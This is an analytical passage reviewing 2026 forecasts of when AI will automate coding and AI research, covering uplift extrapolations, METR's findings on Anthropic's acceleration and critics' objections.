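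Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *T* the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, then

time remaining = *T* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months it takes 15 months, until November 2027. Other plausible values change the date more:

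| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on METR's trials. The threshold of 32 is the median in the full model. Raising the threshold by more than half adds only about four months to the forecast, so exactly how good an Automated Coder must be is a fairly minor question. The current uplift matters much more when it is small, because an uplift of 1.04 is several doublings behind an uplift of 2.

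The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos, was above the long-term trend. Staff probably exaggerate their gains. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor, but it makes the estimate too short if they exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about the tools.

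A separate method extrapolates revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can measure revenue accurately, but they don't know how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He chose many of the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The group acknowledges that it may have unknowingly chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

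### Is the world keeping up with *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo also checks his forecasts by comparing events with the original scenario. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, he stretches the rest of the schedule to match. When the group first graded the scenario, it estimated the pace at about 65%, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in 2028. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it averaged them. At 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

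The average combines very different results. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI's progress, pointed out that the first grading put uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average, but neither directly measures how useful AI is at work. Revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

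Uplift scored low partly because the scenario's prediction started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The group lowered that estimate after publishing the scenario. Measured against the original prediction, today's uplift looks worse, even if it has grown quickly since early 2025.

The group is happy with its description of early 2026 as a time of coding automation. It predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind, and they are about four months behind on the index. Its mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because it described China's government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for compute, and apparently neither had happened. The group thinks its largest error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI, though it wonders whether it picked a bad survey to measure this.

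The forecasters grade their own predictions and decide which ones count. In August they dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and left out the largest Chinese company's compute for lack of data. These choices seem reasonable, but Sarma and colleagues argue that institutions independent of the forecasters should test influential models of this kind, as happens in climate science and economics.

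### Four revisions in a year

The group revised its forecasts in both directions:

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrected model of AI-assisted research |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Little changed | New methods using uplift and revenue |
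| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

For the early 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project used METR's updated set of tasks and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks that an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change reflects his judgment about what the milestone requires, independent of the trend in time horizons.

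The November revision was larger than it looks in the table, because it concerns a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates but gave only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR was likely during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

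### From a doubling to a multiplier of 1.7

METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to divide the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

AI then contributes a factor of about 1.7 and everything else a factor of about 1.15, which multiply to about 2. METR's more precise estimate of 1.9 for the total speedup also gives an AI contribution of about 1.7. The earlier figure of 1.8 comes from taking 80% of the added speed instead. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 or 3, which would imply AI contributions of 1.2 and 2.4 by the same calculation.

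A multiplier of 1.7 implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI hasn't accelerated. If better algorithms normally provide between half and two-thirds of overall progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 6 to 9. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9.

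She then raises this to about 10, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. That is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported in October. Applying Greenblatt's formula directly to the overall speedup gives only 2.9, but this shortcut ignores the part of progress due to training compute. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower than 10. Each step magnifies errors in the one before, and squaring magnifies them most.

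An uplift of 10 would have greatly surprised the forecasters in August. Kokotajlo's numbers implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. In fewer than 4% of simulations with his settings, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that month.

### Six ways to extend the trend

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on a single model for the new date. They made several simple extrapolations, then ran the full model again:

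| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only acceleration | During 2027 |
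| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because nearly all the methods use recent data from Anthropic. Davidson's model also assumes that software alone can sustain the acceleration, which is one of the main points in dispute.

The six automation levels run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of its work, which corresponds to the fourth level. Public evidence suggests that companies are close to handing AI the execution of research, such as writing code and filtering data. But an SAR also has to decide what research to do, and a trend in who does the work may be little help in predicting when AI can take over those decisions.

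For the last row, the forecasters ran many simulations with random parameter values and kept only those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's figure. In these runs, the median SAR date was February 2027, and AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution in May to be 1.2, the dates moved later because this ruled out many of the fastest simulations.

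Keeping only the runs that match the observed result is a standard way to update a model, but it works badly if the model has an error that no choice of settings can fix. This model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so such an error is a serious possibility, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. Their own forecasts are later than the filtered result of February, so they seem to have discounted it too.

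### Objections to the November update

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 1.7 itself in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale under Greenblatt's formula. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. The multiplier from AI labour would then be about 1.4.

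METR's finding on training compute doesn't resolve this, because experiments use a separate share of the chips. It may be fair to credit AI with the past year's extra experiments, since the company would not have wanted them otherwise. But the distinction between AI labour and chips matters for the next year, because AI labour can grow as software improves, whereas a company has to buy more chips or take them from other uses.

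Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark trends describe real research and contrasts them with data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work.

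These success rates are low for a company supposedly about a year from an SAR, but they have risen quickly. In March they were 23% and 13%, so by October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. By a rough extrapolation, the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time doubled about every three and a half months between March and October. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. Both can be true if agents are attempting longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. An SAR would need that reliability, so Naam's measure is probably more relevant to predicting when one will arrive. However, OpenAI's data may not represent Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

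Other critics object that too much depends on one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the public version "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* had earlier asked the forecasters how volatile their estimates were and whether they could change sharply with little warning. In November, Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

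Large swings are hard to avoid in a model where AI progress speeds up further progress, because a small change in the estimated acceleration moves the later milestones a long way. The dates could also move later again. If further work showed that AI had sped up Anthropic by a factor of only 1.2, the SAR date would presumably return to around 2030.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, criticises the swing from the other side. He thinks the companies had already said enough about their progress, and that forecasters who were shocked by METR's report should have shortened their timelines months earlier. Still, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a realistic possibility. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

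### Later dates

Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be later than the group's date for an SAR, even though automating projects is less demanding, since an SAR must also choose them. Mother Jones found that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

Forecasters without a stake in a particular model have given acceleration lower odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, fitting advances like those of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields, gave 8%, or 18% if AI beats human researchers at month-long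 projects. These answers predate METR's report, but the superforecasters apparently doubted that even very capable research AI would triple the pace of progress.

A simpler version of the AI Futures Model also gives a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. The model dates from February, so it doesn't reflect the faster progress later that year. In most of its simulations, research output still grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without superhuman research taste.
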